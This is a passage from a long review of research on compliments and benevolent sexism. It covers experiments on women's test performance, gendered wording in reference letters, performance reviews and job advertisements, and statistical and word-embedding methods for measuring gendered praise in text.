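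Across four experiments, women did worse on tests of problem-solving and working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) after the benevolent remarks than after the hostile ones. In the first two experiments, the researchers ruled out the possibility that women found the benevolent recruiter more sexist, the situation less pleasant or the test less worth the effort.

The third experiment by Dardenne and colleagues is the most relevant to compliments. The promise of help in the other version could have unsettled the women, so the researchers also tested the belief that women have good qualities that men lack, without any offer of help. The women again performed worse. Similarly, an experiment by Vescio, Gervais and colleagues (2005) found that women whose male boss praised them generously but gave them few of the resources that mattered did worse at solving problems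 than women who received no such praise.

Dardenne and colleagues proposed that intrusive thoughts explain the effect. A woman who hears an openly hostile remark can attribute it to the speaker's prejudice and continue with the test. If the remark is friendly, she may wonder whether he doubts she can do the job, and whether he is right. Such thoughts take up working memory that she needs for the questions. In the fourth experiment, women who heard the benevolent version reported more of these thoughts, which accounted for the whole difference in performance.

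This explanation is plausible, but the researchers measured the intrusive thoughts without controlling them. People struggling with a test have more reason to doubt themselves, so poor performance could have caused some of these thoughts. Women who identified strongly with other women were better protected against the hostile remarks but not against the benevolent ones, which fits the idea that a friendly remark is harder to dismiss.

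### "A very smart girl"

Asking people after a test what they were thinking relies on their memory, but in *Clever Girl* (2019), Lamarche, Seery and colleagues measured bodily responses during the test. When people work on something that matters to them, their hearts beat faster and harder. If they feel able to cope, their arteries also relax and their hearts pump more blood, a pattern psychologists call challenge. If they don't, both of these responses are weaker, a pattern called threat.

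The researchers gave 73 women students a word puzzle so hard that they solved fewer than one item in 12 on average. A man then encouraged them over an intercom. He told some of them that they seemed like "a very smart girl", that he knew it was hard not to get emotional, and that they would do well if they kept their nerves under control. He told the others that they seemed like "a very smart person" and would do well if they kept thinking creatively. During an easier set of puzzles, the women who had heard the first version showed more of the threat pattern, by about half a standard deviation, but both groups were equally engaged in the task.

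Their scores did not differ significantly, however. They did rate themselves as less skilled at the task, but this was the only one of eight questions about the task on which the groups differed, and one difference in eight could be due to chance.

The two messages differed in more than their sexism. The first also warned the listener that she might panic, and a man told not to let his nerves get the better of him might become tense too. Lamarche and colleagues tested no men and had no version in which the only change was from "person" to "girl". The study shows that this particular encouragement backfired, but not which part of it was responsible.

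An earlier cardiovascular experiment only partly supports this finding. Lamarche and colleagues describe how Salomon, Burgess and Bosson (2015) told women that they could skip the hardest part of a task, either because women find it upsetting, because women struggle with it, or because a computer had chosen at random. Women who heard the first, benevolent reason took longer than the others to return to their resting state afterwards. But during the task, which is when Lamarche and colleagues found their effect, these women hardly differed from those who heard about the computer.

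### Compliments that did no harm

Tiggemann and Boundy (2008) had a woman tell some participants that she liked their top. The compliment improved mood and had no effect on tests of logical reasoning and spatial orientation, but it increased body shame among women high in self-objectification. Kahalon and colleagues, who describe the experiment, suspected that the compliment was too weak to affect performance because it came from a woman and was about clothing. They may be right, and this was partly why they used counsellors of the other sex. But their own compliment was also mild, and none of these experiments compared the same words from a man and from a woman.

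In *Self-objectification and compliment type*, Fea and Brannon (2006) gave 185 women students a compliment or a neutral remark during mock interviews. Women high in self-objectification felt less bad after a compliment on their looks or character than after a neutral remark. A supplementary study of 53 people suggested that this is because such women's self-esteem depends heavily on other people's approval. If so, a manager who wants to cheer a woman up can compliment her character instead of her looks.

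Other women dislike being reminded of such compliments. For their conference poster *The Impact of Appearance Compliments on Women’s Mood and Self-Objectification*, Navrange and Engeln (2024) asked 219 students to write about the same three kinds of memory as in Kahalon's Study 1. Those who wrote about a man's compliment on their looks felt more disgust and anger, and self-objectified more. Results were probably more positive in other studies because the compliments were different. Laboratory compliments are polite because an ethics committee has to approve them, while a woman recalling men's remarks about her looks may remember one shouted from a car.

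Sexist remarks can also have the opposite effect from the one Dardenne and colleagues found. In *If Stigmatized, Self-Esteem Is not Enough*, Fedi and Rollero (2016) had 178 Italian women, with an average age of 43, read a summary of other people's opinions about women. Among women who identified strongly with other women, those who read hostile or benevolent opinions rated their own chances of becoming a chief executive higher than those who read that the sexes are alike. The researchers hadn't predicted this and suggested that the women were pushing back without realising it. The result is fragile, because Fedi and Rollero report the increase as significant, but the test statistic they give falls just short of the usual threshold.

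### Do the results repeat?

The experiments show fairly consistently that benevolent remarks and appearance compliments can make people focus on themselves. The women in Kahalon's pilot study and in Navrange and Engeln's larger study thought more about their looks, and Dardenne's participants worried more about their competence. The evidence on performance is less consistent. Scores fell in all four of Dardenne's experiments and in Kahalon's Study 2. In Kahalon's Study 1, they fell clearly only among some of the women, and neither Lamarche and colleagues nor Tiggemann and Boundy found a significant decline.

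Researchers also disagree about which women are most at risk. In Hildebrand's interviews, only women who rejected benevolent sexism reacted badly to "honey". In Lamarche's study, women with traditional views of gender seemed to react most strongly to "smart girl", though that difference narrowly missed significance. Both findings could be true, since a word might annoy a feminist while a more traditional woman takes it to heart without noticing. But in small samples, apparent differences between kinds of people are often due to chance, as may have happened with self-objectification in Kahalon's Study 1.

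Small samples are another problem. Lamarche and colleagues calculated that with 73 women they had an 80% chance of detecting an effect that explained 10% of the variation in responses, and a 50% chance of detecting one half as large. An experiment of this size will miss many modest effects. If it does detect one, its estimate is probably too large, because a smaller estimate wouldn't have been statistically significant. In Kahalon's Study 2, one sentence about a photograph lowered women's scores by about half a standard deviation. That is a large effect for such a mild remark, and the true effect is probably smaller.

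Larger, preregistered replications would help most, but there are few. Kahalon's Study 2 retested the idea of Study 1, but the same team ran it and used a different method. Navrange and Engeln were independent and had more than twice as many participants as Study 1, but their poster reports feelings, not maths scores. There is better evidence for a related effect of language. *The impact of gender-exclusive language on women’s anticipated ostracism* is a preregistered replication of a 2011 study by Stout and Dasgupta on job descriptions with wording that leaves women out. As in the original, women who read such a description expected more exclusion at work than women who read an inclusive one (5.1 against 3.3). They also felt less motivated to do the job. This makes it more believable that small choices of wording affect women, but the wording tested wasn't a compliment.

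All these experiments measured reactions within minutes. Kahalon and colleagues suggest that the effects might build up, since women receive appearance compliments so often. That is possible, but people also get used to things they hear every day, and a 15-minute drop in concentration matters only if the person has something demanding to do in that time. It also matters who gives the compliment. Kahalon and colleagues excluded compliments from partners, and they cite a study by Carriere and Kluck (2014) in which women whose partners complimented their looks were more satisfied with the relationship.

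For these reasons, the researchers only ask teachers and managers to be aware that compliments on appearance may do harm where people need to concentrate. They don't want rules against such compliments. An interviewer who follows this advice loses very little even if the effect turns out to be tiny, because he can still tell the candidate afterwards that he liked her answers.

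## Do kind words hold women back in hiring and promotion?

For kind words in a reference to keep a woman from getting a job, writers must describe women differently from men, readers must think less of a candidate because of the difference, and that lower opinion must change who gets the job. There is a lot of research on what writers do, less on what readers conclude, and very little on who gets hired.

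### What people write in reference letters

In *Exploring the color of glass*, Trix and Psenka (2003) examined 312 recommendation letters for people whom a large American medical school hired between 1992 and 1995. They found that 15% of the letters for women lacked something basic, such as any detail of the candidate's record, compared with 6% of those for men. One writer called a doctor "knowledgeable, pleasant, and easy to get along with" and added almost nothing else about her.

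Trix and Psenka also counted "doubt raisers", which include open criticism, hedges, irrelevant remarks and faint praise. One writer, for instance, reported that a woman "worked hard on projects that she accepted". Doubt raisers appeared in 24% of the letters for women and 12% of those for men. Writers called women compassionate, or good at relating to patients and staff, in 16% of letters, against 4% for men. They also used more "grindstone words", such as "hardworking" and "conscientious", for women (34% against 23%). The words "accomplishment" and "achievement" appeared in 13% of the men's letters and 3% of the women's.

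Only 89 of these letters were for women, and Trix and Psenka didn't compare the candidates' qualifications. Everyone in the sample got the job, so the letters can't show whether such wording makes anyone less likely to get an offer.

Later researchers mostly used software to count words from fixed lists. Madera, Hebl and Martin (2009), in *Gender and Letters of Recommendation for Academia*, analysed 624 letters for 194 applicants for psychology posts at an American university. Writers used more communal adjectives, such as "kind" and "helpful", for women and more agentic ones, such as "ambitious" and "independent", for men. Both differences were small (standardised coefficients of 0.16). Each kind of adjective made up less than 1% of the text, or about four words in a 500-word letter, so one or two words can noticeably change a letter's score.

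Schmader, Whitehead and Wysocki (2007) studied 886 recommendation letters for 235 men and 42 women in chemistry and biochemistry. They report that the letters for men and women were more similar than different (quoted on the economist Chris Blattman's blog). But writers used more "standout" words, such as "superb" and "unparalleled", for men, even though the men were no better qualified.

In the largest of these studies, *Gender Differences in Reference Letters* (2022), Eberhardt, Facchini and Rueda collected 11,846 letters for 3,721 economics candidates who applied to a British university between 2017 and 2021. They concentrated on the last 200 words, where writers usually sum up the candidate. Writers used only about 0.05 standard deviations more grindstone words for women. In *Novel Measures Reveal Subtle Gender Bias in Academic Job Recommendations* (2021), Bernstein, Macy and colleagues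 compared 2,206 letters from particle physics, where few researchers are women, and social science, where most are.

| Letters | Words for warmth | Words for hard work | Standout words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine (Trix and Psenka) | More for women | More for women | In as many letters for women, but repeated more for men |
| Psychology (Madera and colleagues) | More for women | Not reported | Not reported |
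| Chemistry (Schmader and colleagues) | Not counted | No clear difference | More for men |
| Economics (Eberhardt and colleagues) | No clear difference, in a list that also covers teaching | More for women | No clear difference |
| Physics (Bernstein and colleagues) | No clear difference | More for women, in letters by men | No clear difference |
| Social science (Bernstein and colleagues) | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

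The evidence that writers praise women for hard work is therefore stronger than the evidence that they praise women for kindness. Findings from letters for junior doctors are also inconsistent. In neurology, *Linguistic Analysis of Racial and Gender Biases in Letters of Recommendation* reports no significant gender differences in its main analysis of 431 letters. In radiology, writers described women as slightly more agentic than men.

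Bernstein and colleagues suspected that fixed word lists hide some differences. If writers more often call women "creative" and men "innovative", the two differences can cancel out in a list that contains both words. So they started with every word in the letters and kept those that writers used at different rates for women and men. Two of the researchers then discarded words irrelevant to a recommendation, without knowing whether writers had used each word more for women or for men.

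In social science, 12 of the 16 remaining terms of praise were more common in letters for women. In physics, nine of 11 were more common in letters for men, including words for talent and creativity. But contrary to the stereotype, "brilliant" and related words appeared in 8.6% of the physics letters for women and only 3.4% of those for men. Individual words from this search are weak evidence, because only 39 of the physics candidates were women and some of the thousands of words searched will always differ by chance.

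### Are the women and men simply different?

Even accurate letters about men and women would differ if the women in a sample really were kinder or had published less. *Gender Bias in Letters of Recommendation for Cardiothoracic Surgery Applicants* reports that letters for men were longer than those for women (518 words against 492). But the men also had better exam results (an average percentile of 61 against 51), and the extra words may have described those results.

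The usual solution is to control for qualifications statistically, as Madera and colleagues did for publications, honours, teaching experience and years of training. Doing so makes it less likely that men got more agentic adjectives only because they had achieved more. It helps much less with the communal adjectives, because a CV doesn't record how kind somebody is. Madera and colleagues acknowledge that the women may really have been warmer. They also suggest that a writer might think a man and a woman equally warm but feel more comfortable saying so about the woman.

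The candidate's field also affects the wording of a letter. A letter for a specialist in child development will mention children and families more than one for a specialist in memory, whoever the candidates are. Eberhardt and colleagues controlled for field, publications and university, and the difference in grindstone words remained. It also remained when they compared candidates from the same university, and when they looked only at applied economics, where long hours of data collection might make diligence more relevant.

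The researchers then compared letters that the same person had written for women and for men, so that an effusive writer couldn't distort the result. Writers who had recommended relatively few women used more grindstone words and fewer ability words for women than for men. The difference was smaller among more experienced writers. Perhaps they had learned from the women they had supervised, or perhaps women had sought out supervisors who already took them seriously.

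None of these methods can rule out a real difference in the trait being described. If female economists work harder on average than men with similar records, their supervisors are right to mention it. The best-controlled studies show that writers describe women and men with similar CVs a little differently, but they don't show that the descriptions are wrong.

### What do readers conclude?

Madera and colleagues removed names from the letters in their own study, replaced "he" and "she" with "he/she", and gave the letters to six psychology professors. Each professor read 100 letters that the others didn't see and 25 that all six read, and rated how hireable each applicant seemed. Letters with a larger share of communal language got lower ratings (a standardised coefficient of −0.28). Agentic language made no significant difference.

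The professors didn't know which letters described women, so they can't have judged kind women more harshly than kind men. A man with a similarly warm letter presumably did just as badly. On this evidence, women are at a disadvantage because their letters contain more of these words. The effect was too small to show in the overall results, where women's letters got about the same ratings as men's.

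The kind words themselves may not have put the professors off. Madera and colleagues measured communal language as a share of the text, so that share could be higher simply because the writer had little to say about someone's research. Their measure for this part of the study also included ordinary words about people, such as "colleagues" and "family". The professors may have been reacting to what the letters left out, as a reader of Grice's letter about the philosophy student would. A better test would be to add "she is kind and supportive" to half the copies of a strong letter and see whether the ratings fall.

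The closest experiment is *Raising Doubt in Letters of Recommendation for Academia* (2019), by Madera, Hebl and three others, in which 305 professors evaluated letters to test the effect of doubt raisers. Some kinds of doubt raiser lowered the professors' opinion of the candidate, whether the candidate was a woman or a man. *Why so Few, Still?*, a review of research on women in universities, adds that one such sentence in an otherwise positive letter was enough to lower ratings of competence, and gives the example "She is unlikely to become a superstar, but she is very solid". This is good evidence that faint praise hurts candidates, but few people would consider that sentence a compliment, so it tells us little about whether words like "caring" or "helpful" hurt them too.

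### Who gets the job?

Eberhardt and colleagues searched personal websites, university records and LinkedIn to find out where the economists went next. Among those who stayed in universities, women whose letters contained more grindstone words were less likely to get a job at one of the top 200 institutions. Each additional standard deviation of these words lowered a woman's chance by about 2.5 percentage points and made almost no difference to a man's.

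Their teaching and citizenship list is more relevant to kind words, because it includes "friendly" and "excellent colleague" as well as praise for teaching. An additional standard deviation of these words was associated with a drop of about 3.5 percentage points in a woman's chance of a top-200 job, and again with hardly any change for a man. But it was also associated with a slightly higher chance that a woman would find an academic job at all.

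These are correlations, and Eberhardt and colleagues say more research is needed to establish cause. A woman who loves teaching may get a letter that praises her teaching and then choose a college that values it. References are also only one part of an application, alongside interviews and the research itself. Eberhardt and colleagues also report that women were more likely than men to get academic jobs, so any harm from the wording didn't leave women worse off overall on that measure.

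### "Compassionate" and "analytical" in performance reviews

In *The Power of Language* (2018), David Smith and colleagues studied performance evaluations of more than 4,000 people training as officers at an American military academy. Their peers described them by choosing from a list of 89 positive and negative words. Women and men had similar grades and fitness scores and received about the same number of positive words, but women received more negative ones. Among the positive words, "analytical" stood out for men and "compassionate" for women.

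An officer needs to be both analytical and compassionate, but a commander choosing someone to plan an operation will probably look for "analytical" first. The similar grades make it unlikely that the women were worse at analysis, but they can't show whether the women were more compassionate. Smith and colleagues didn't track which trainees the military later promoted.

Medical schools write similar evaluations of their students. KevinMD's *Let's rethink letters of recommendation* (2023) cites a 2019 analysis in which teachers mentioned personal attributes, such as being "lovely", more often for women. Like "a delight to have around", "lovely" is a problem mainly if it replaces praise for the student's work.

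Even the same description can bring women and men different rewards. In *Inside the Black Box of Organizational Life*, Shelley Correll and colleagues (2020) analysed managers' written reviews and numerical ratings at a large American technology company. Men whose managers described them as taking charge tended to get the highest ratings, but women described in the same way did not get the same benefit. If this is typical, replacing "supportive" with "takes charge" in a woman's review wouldn't be enough to get her the rating a man would get.

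The study covered one company, and the words may not have influenced the ratings, since a manager may decide on a rating first and then write the review to justify it. The better evidence about promotion itself comes from scores instead of words. Alan Benson, Danielle Li and Kelly Shue studied nearly 30,000 employees of a North American retail chain. Women received higher ratings than men for their current performance but lower ratings for their potential, and the lower potential ratings explained between 30% and 50% of the gap in promotions. So praise for a woman's current work doesn't necessarily lead to a better job, although these managers may have given high scores without using kind words.

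### Do words in job advertisements put women off?

Job applicants have to draw conclusions from the advertisements they read. In *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality* (2011), Danielle Gaucher, Justin Friesen and Aaron Kay counted words from two lists they had made in about 4,000 Canadian advertisements. One list had words associated with stereotypes of men, such as "competitive", "dominant" and "leader", and the other had words associated with stereotypes of women, such as "supportive", "understanding" and "interpersonal".

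Advertisements in fields where most workers were men contained more of the masculine words. The feminine words showed no such difference, so employers weren't using "supportive" mainly to advertise jobs that women usually do. The masculine words may also have described the work accurately. Engineers analyse things, so an advertisement for an engineer is likely to mention analysis.

To test the effect of wording separately from the type of job, Gaucher and colleagues wrote two versions of advertisements for the same jobs and showed them to students. Students who read the masculine versions guessed that more men worked there. Women also found these jobs less appealing, apparently because they expected not to belong rather than because they doubted their skills. This is good evidence that wording can affect people's impressions of a job, but each experiment had fewer than 120 participants, and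 none of the participants was looking for one of the jobs.

In field experiments for *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process*, Emilio Castilla and Hye Jin Rho (2023) varied the gendered wording of job postings and recorded who actually applied. The effects on women's applications were too small to matter in practice, possibly because job seekers care more about pay, hours and location than about an adjective. The students in the earlier experiments had little else to judge by, because the researchers varied only the wording.

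Other field experiments suggest that the content of an advertisement matters more than its wording. Jeffrey Flory, Andreas Leibbrandt and John List (2015) advertised jobs to nearly 9,000 people in the United States and varied how the employer would pay them. Pay that depended on outperforming a co-worker discouraged women more than men. The word "competitive" accurately described jobs with that pay scheme, and a friendlier word would only have concealed it.

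Lourdes Del Carpio and Maria Guadalupe (2022) changed the message about a software training course for women in Peru. One version added the story of a successful graduate and information about women's prospects in technology. About 15% of the women who saw it applied, compared with 7% of those who saw the standard message. The course was only for women, so the experiment doesn't show how men would have reacted. The experiment also changed much more than adjectives, since the new message gave women facts about whether people like them succeed.

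### What wording checkers can and can't do

Gaucher and colleagues' lists are the basis of Gender Decoder, a free website by Kat Matfield that checks job advertisements. It counts words that begin with certain letters, such as "compet" and "lead" on the masculine list or "support" and "commit" on the feminine one, then compares the two totals and labels the text masculine-coded, feminine-coded or neutral.

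For example, an employer might enter this advertisement: "You will lead a team of analysts in a competitive market. We are committed to supporting new staff. Your responsibilities will include training." The program counts "lead", "analysts" and "competitive" as masculine, and "committed", "supporting" and "responsibilities" as feminine. With three of each, it rates the advertisement as neutral. If the employer changes "lead" to "run", the rating becomes feminine-coded, though the job is the same.

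Two of those six matches are clearly mistakes. "Analysts" is a job title, and "responsibilities" appears in advertisements for almost any job. The lists for reference letters have similar problems. Schmader and colleagues' list of standout words includes anything that ends in "est", to catch words like "brightest". Taken literally, it would also include "test" and "interest". Their list of grindstone words includes everything that begins with "work", so a mention of a chemist's "work on polymers" would count as praise for her diligence.

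Word counts also don't distinguish words about the applicant from words about other people. Madera and colleagues point out that their software scored an applicant the same for being conscientious as for having worked with a conscientious assistant. To check their measures, they had three people rate how communal and how agentic each letter made the applicant sound. These ratings correlated only very weakly with the word counts (0.12 to 0.19). Across hundreds of letters, such errors may partly cancel out, but in a single letter they can easily outweigh any real bias.

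Word checkers can still be useful as a prompt. A manager who sees "caring" highlighted in a letter about a woman may ask herself whether she would have written it about a man, and whether she has left out the woman's results. She has to answer both questions herself, because the program has only the one letter and no record of what the woman achieved. Checkers also miss obstacles described without any listed word, such as a requirement to be free every evening, which would rule out many parents.

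Deleting the highlighted words can make a letter worse. "Compassionate" is relevant praise for a doctor. One of the strongest letters for a woman in Trix and Psenka's collection called her "thorough and careful", but the writer also explained that she designed sound experiments and ran her own funded project, so the words supported a detailed account of her ability.

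## How can a pattern of praise be measured across many texts?

A stereotype in praise shows only when someone compares many descriptions of women with many descriptions of similar men, because a single compliment may simply be true. The simplest way to compare them is to count words.

### Counting words

Suppose a university has 1,000 reference letters for women and 1,000 for men with similar records. "Warm" appears in 300 of the letters for women and 150 of the letters for men. The odds of finding the word are 300 to 700, or 0.43, in a letter for a woman and 150 to 850, or 0.18, in a letter for a man. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 2.4. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and a ratio below 1 would mean the word was more common in letters for men.

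Women's letters are exactly twice as likely to contain the word "warm" (30% against 15%), even though the odds ratio is 2.43. Researchers often prefer odds ratios because they show an equally strong association whether researchers count the letters with the word or those without it. Counting the letters without "warm" changes the odds ratio to 1 divided by 2.43, while the ratio of the shares changes from 2 to 0.82.

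The two sets of letters may still be equally positive. If "brilliant" appears in 150 of the women's letters and 300 of the men's, the differences cancel out, and a program that measured only valence would find no difference between the sets. Researchers can use the same calculation on letters that language models write.

### Why rare words mislead

If "radiant" appears in three of the women's letters and none of the men's, the odds for men are zero and the odds ratio is infinite. "Radiant" then goes to the top of the list because of only three letters, all of which one enthusiastic professor could have written.

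Burt Monroe, Michael Colaresi and Kevin Quinn described a widely used correction in *Fightin' Words* (2008), a paper on finding the words that distinguish political parties. Researchers start with a prior, an assumption they make before comparing the groups. Here, they could assume that women's and men's letters use each word equally often. They then add, say, 100 imaginary letters to each group, in which every word appears at its overall rate. "Warm" appears in 22.5% of all the letters, so each group gains 22.5 imaginary letters with the word. For "radiant", each gains only 0.15.

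They then take the logarithm of the new odds ratio, so that equally strong differences in opposite directions have the same size but opposite signs. Finally, they divide this logarithm by its standard error, which measures how much the logarithm would vary by chance.

| | "Warm" | "Radiant" |
|---|---|---|
| Letters for women | 300 of 1,000 | 3 of 1,000 |
| Letters for men | 150 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |
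| Plain odds ratio | 2.43 | Infinite |
| Odds ratio with the prior | 2.23 | 21 |
| Log-odds divided by standard error | 7.6 | 1.2 |

With the prior alone, "radiant" still has the larger ratio, and only the last step puts "warm" ahead. A score above 2 or below −2 would be unusual for a single word if there were no real difference. But someone who tests 5,000 words should expect roughly 250 such scores by chance, so long lists need a stricter threshold. The results also depend on how strong a prior the researcher chooses. With 1,000 imaginary letters in each group instead of 100, the odds ratio for "warm" would fall to 1.54.

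### Word embeddings

A word embedding can capture similar associations between two words even if they seldom appear in the same sentence. An embedding is a list of numbers, often 300, that represents a word. A program learns these numbers from the words that appear nearby in a large body of text. Embeddings also reduce the problem of people writing "male nurse" more often than "female nurse". Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "nurse" is still closer to "female" in an embedding, because the program learns from all the contexts in which each word appears.

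To compare two words, researchers treat each list of numbers as an arrow and calculate the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Here u · v means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results, and |u| is the length of the arrow u. The answer is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

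Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, used this measure to look for human biases in ordinary text. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) adapts a psychological test in which people sort words as fast as they can and are quicker when the paired words seem to belong together. The researchers gave the formula in a 2016 draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*.

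The WEAT needs four lists of words. To study praise, X could contain communal words, Y agentic words, A words for women and B words for men. The association of a single word w with women is

s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) for all a in A − average of cos(w, b) for all b in B

The result of the whole test is an effect size, which can't exceed 2:

effect size = (average s of the words in X − average s of the words in Y) / standard deviation of s across all the words in X and Y

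With invented numbers and two words in each list, the calculation might look like this:

| Word | Average similarity to "she" and "woman" | Average similarity to "he" and "man" | Difference (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Caring | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Brilliant | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Driven | 0.18 | 0.28 | −0.10 |

The communal words average 0.10 and the agentic words −0.08, a difference of 0.18. The standard deviation is 0.092, so the effect size is 1.95, almost the maximum.

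A result based on only four words proves very little. To check a result against chance, researchers shuffle the words of X and Y into new lists and count how often the effect is as large. Four words can be split into two such lists in only six ways, so a random shuffle would produce an effect that large one time in six. Real tests use more words, but *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) notes that the lists are usually still small and that many studies include no neutral words for comparison.

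In the draft, Caliskan and colleagues used eight male names, eight female names, eight career words such as "salary" and eight family words such as "wedding". The male names were closer to the career words and the female names to the family words, with an effect size of 1.81 and a less than one in a thousand probability of arising by chance. They also found that the association of 50 occupations with women had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women who worked in them. An embedding therefore contains facts as well as prejudices. If "caring" is close to "woman", one reason may be that most paid carers are women.

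Researchers can also use embeddings to measure which topics are associated with each gender separately from how positive or negative the associations are. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) reports no clear difference in how closely male and female names were associated with positive and negative emotions. Female names can be closer to "wedding" and male names to "salary" without either group being closer to pleasant words.

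### Can the bias be removed from an embedding?

A year before the WEAT appeared in print, Bolukbasi and colleagues used simple arithmetic to complete analogies with an embedding learned from Google News articles. The results included sensible analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", but also "she is to nurse as he is to surgeon" and "she is to charming as he is to affable".

Bolukbasi and colleagues also argued that associating women with even a flattering word like "attractive" can lead to discrimination if it weakens their association with other words, such as "professional". For example, a search engine that relied on a word embedding with these associations might rank women lower when a recruiter searched for "professional". The researchers didn't test whether an association with "attractive" actually weakens the one with "professional".

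Their correction starts with pairs such as "she" and "he". From the differences within ten pairs, a program works out a gender direction, g, an arrow of length 1. It then removes the part of each neutral word that lies along that direction:

corrected w = w − (w · g) g

After the correction, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he". Words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", keep their gender. The corrected embedding did about as well as the original on standard tests of word meaning.

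Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argued that debiasing word embeddings mostly hides the gender bias. "Nurse" may no longer be close to "she", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", so words stereotyped as female remain grouped together.

One test used a program to sort the 500 most female-leaning and 500 most male-leaning words from the original embedding into two groups by similarity, leaving out words that are gendered by definition. Before the embedding was corrected for gender bias, the groups matched the words' original leanings 99.9% of the time. Afterward, they still matched 92.5% of the time. In another test on the corrected embedding, a program trained on 1,000 words and their original leanings correctly guessed the leanings of 89% of 4,000 other words. A second correction method, which tries to keep gender separate while the embedding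 is being learned, had similar results.

This is strong evidence that the information survives, and a program that screens CVs could use it without reading a name. It is weaker evidence about stereotypes, because the most female-leaning words included "sassy" and "petite" but also "bra" and "breastfeeding", which would be close together in any accurate model of English. Gonen and Goldberg tested the words that leaned most strongly, so the figures may be lower for words of praise that lean less.

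An older embedding also has only one list of numbers for each word, so it blends "pretty" meaning attractive with "pretty" meaning fairly. In newer models, a word's numbers change with the sentence it appears in. *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings* (2023) describes a version of the WEAT for these models that first places the words in template sentences.

### Sorting adjectives by gender and valence

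"Lovely" can be close to "woman" in an embedding just because the two words appear in similar passages, even if nobody wrote "a lovely woman". *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling* (Hoyle, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues, 2019) examines which adjectives writers apply to women and men. It uses a collection of 3.5 million digitised books in which software had already worked out the grammar of each sentence. This gave the researchers about 37 million pairs of an adjective and the noun it described, such as "brave" and "knight".

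Their statistical model estimates how likely each adjective is to describe a given noun:

probability of the adjective ∝ exp(m + η)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The baseline m reflects how common the adjective is overall. The adjustment η depends on the noun, including its gender, and on whether the adjective is positive, negative or neutral. A dictionary of word sentiment helps the model classify the adjective. Like the prior in the letters example, a penalty in the model keeps the adjustments near zero unless the data support larger ones.

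The positive adjectives most typical of women included "pretty", "fair", "beautiful", "lovely", "charming", "chaste" and "virtuous". Those for men included "faithful", "responsible", "adventurous", "brave", "rational" and "chivalrous". Among the 200 most typical adjectives for each gender and sentiment, positive adjectives for women were more often about the body. The adjectives for women were no more positive or negative overall than those for men, and the only significant difference in sentiment was that more of the men's adjectives were neutral.

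Hoyle and colleagues compared the results with older surveys of gender stereotypes. The correlation was 0.59 for 63 adjectives that people had labelled as typical of women or men, but only 0.33 for a larger set of 300. Some of the disagreement came from what writers bother to mention. In these books only men are called "effeminate", although people rate the word as highly feminine.

The neutral words for men oddly include "maternal", probably because of phrases like "maternal uncle". Hoyle and colleagues combined books from all periods and genres, so some uses of "gallant" for men and "chaste" for women must come from old romances. Their lists are better evidence of how English-language books have described women than of how people describe them now.

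### Handsome men in amateur fiction

In *Shirtless and Dangerous*, Fast, Vachovsky and Bernstein (2016) studied more recent writing, 1.8 billion words of stories from the website Wattpad. They extracted 42 million actions by characters called "he" or "she" and 4.3 million adjectives. Paid workers sorted the 2,000 most common verbs and adjectives into 16 categories of stereotype, such as "strong", "submissive" and "beautiful". Fast and colleagues then compared how often each category appeared for each gender, adjusting for the stories' more frequent mentions of men. The results, which they call odds ratios, are ratios of average rates, so a value of 2 means that a category appeared twice as often for one gender as for the other.

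Words for strength were 2.02 times as common for male characters. Words for weakness were 1.73 times as common for female characters, and words for submissiveness were 1.66 times as common. Words for beauty, however, were slightly more common for male characters (1.06 times), and this was true in every genre. Writers used "beautiful" 3.3 times as often for female characters, but often called male characters "hot", "gorgeous" or "dreamy".

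The link between women and praise for looks therefore depends on what people are writing and which words a researcher counts. A researcher who counted only "beautiful" would have concluded that these writers admired women's looks much more than men's.

Male and female authors wrote almost the same stereotypes. A program that used them to predict an author's gender was right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. But Fast and colleagues analysed single sentences, and they acknowledge that a plot can change what a sentence means. For example, their count doesn't distinguish a woman who dies leading a rebellion from a helpless beauty who dies in a tower.

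### Stronger stereotypes in richer countries

Researchers can use embeddings to compare languages as well as kinds of writing. In *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language*, Napp (2023) applied the WEAT to text from more than 70 countries, taken from Wikipedia and a large collection of web pages. She measured how strongly each language associated men with careers, maths and science, and women with family and the arts.

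These associations were stronger in richer and more individualistic countries. Across 63 countries, an increase of one standard deviation in national income went with an increase of 0.54 in the combined measure of stereotypes, and the same increase in individualism went with an increase of 0.67. In the American web pages, "salary" was clearly closer to male words and "wedding" to female ones, while the pages from Bangladesh showed almost no difference.

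Napp offers several explanations. People may see a woman's decision to stay at home as an expression of her nature where women are formally free to choose, but as obedience to a rule in a more traditional country. People can also believe that women and men are equal and still believe that they are very different. This may be why a country's texts can contain strong stereotypes even if its people reject the statement that men should protect women.

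The measurements are rough, though. Napp had to translate the word lists and match each language with a country, although people in many countries write in English. The scores from Wikipedia and from the web pages correlated only moderately (0.59). She also chose stereotypes that are common in the West, so she may have missed others that are stronger elsewhere.

None of her tests concerned praise. *Gender differences in body dissatisfaction* comes closer, reporting that embeddings associate beauty and physical appearance with women more strongly in more developed countries.

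### Two centuries of debate in Parliament

Counting which words appear close together can't show whether a speaker praised women in order to keep them out of politics. That requires reading the speech. In *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament*, Khursheed, Sawkar and KhudaBukhsh (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, for most of this reading. They searched by keyword and found 6,531 speeches that might concern women's right to vote. The model classified 2,942 of them as being about women's political rights, and each speaker as for or against those rights. It then labelled hostile and benevolent sexism according to Glick and Fiske's theory, and had to support each label with a quotation from the speech.

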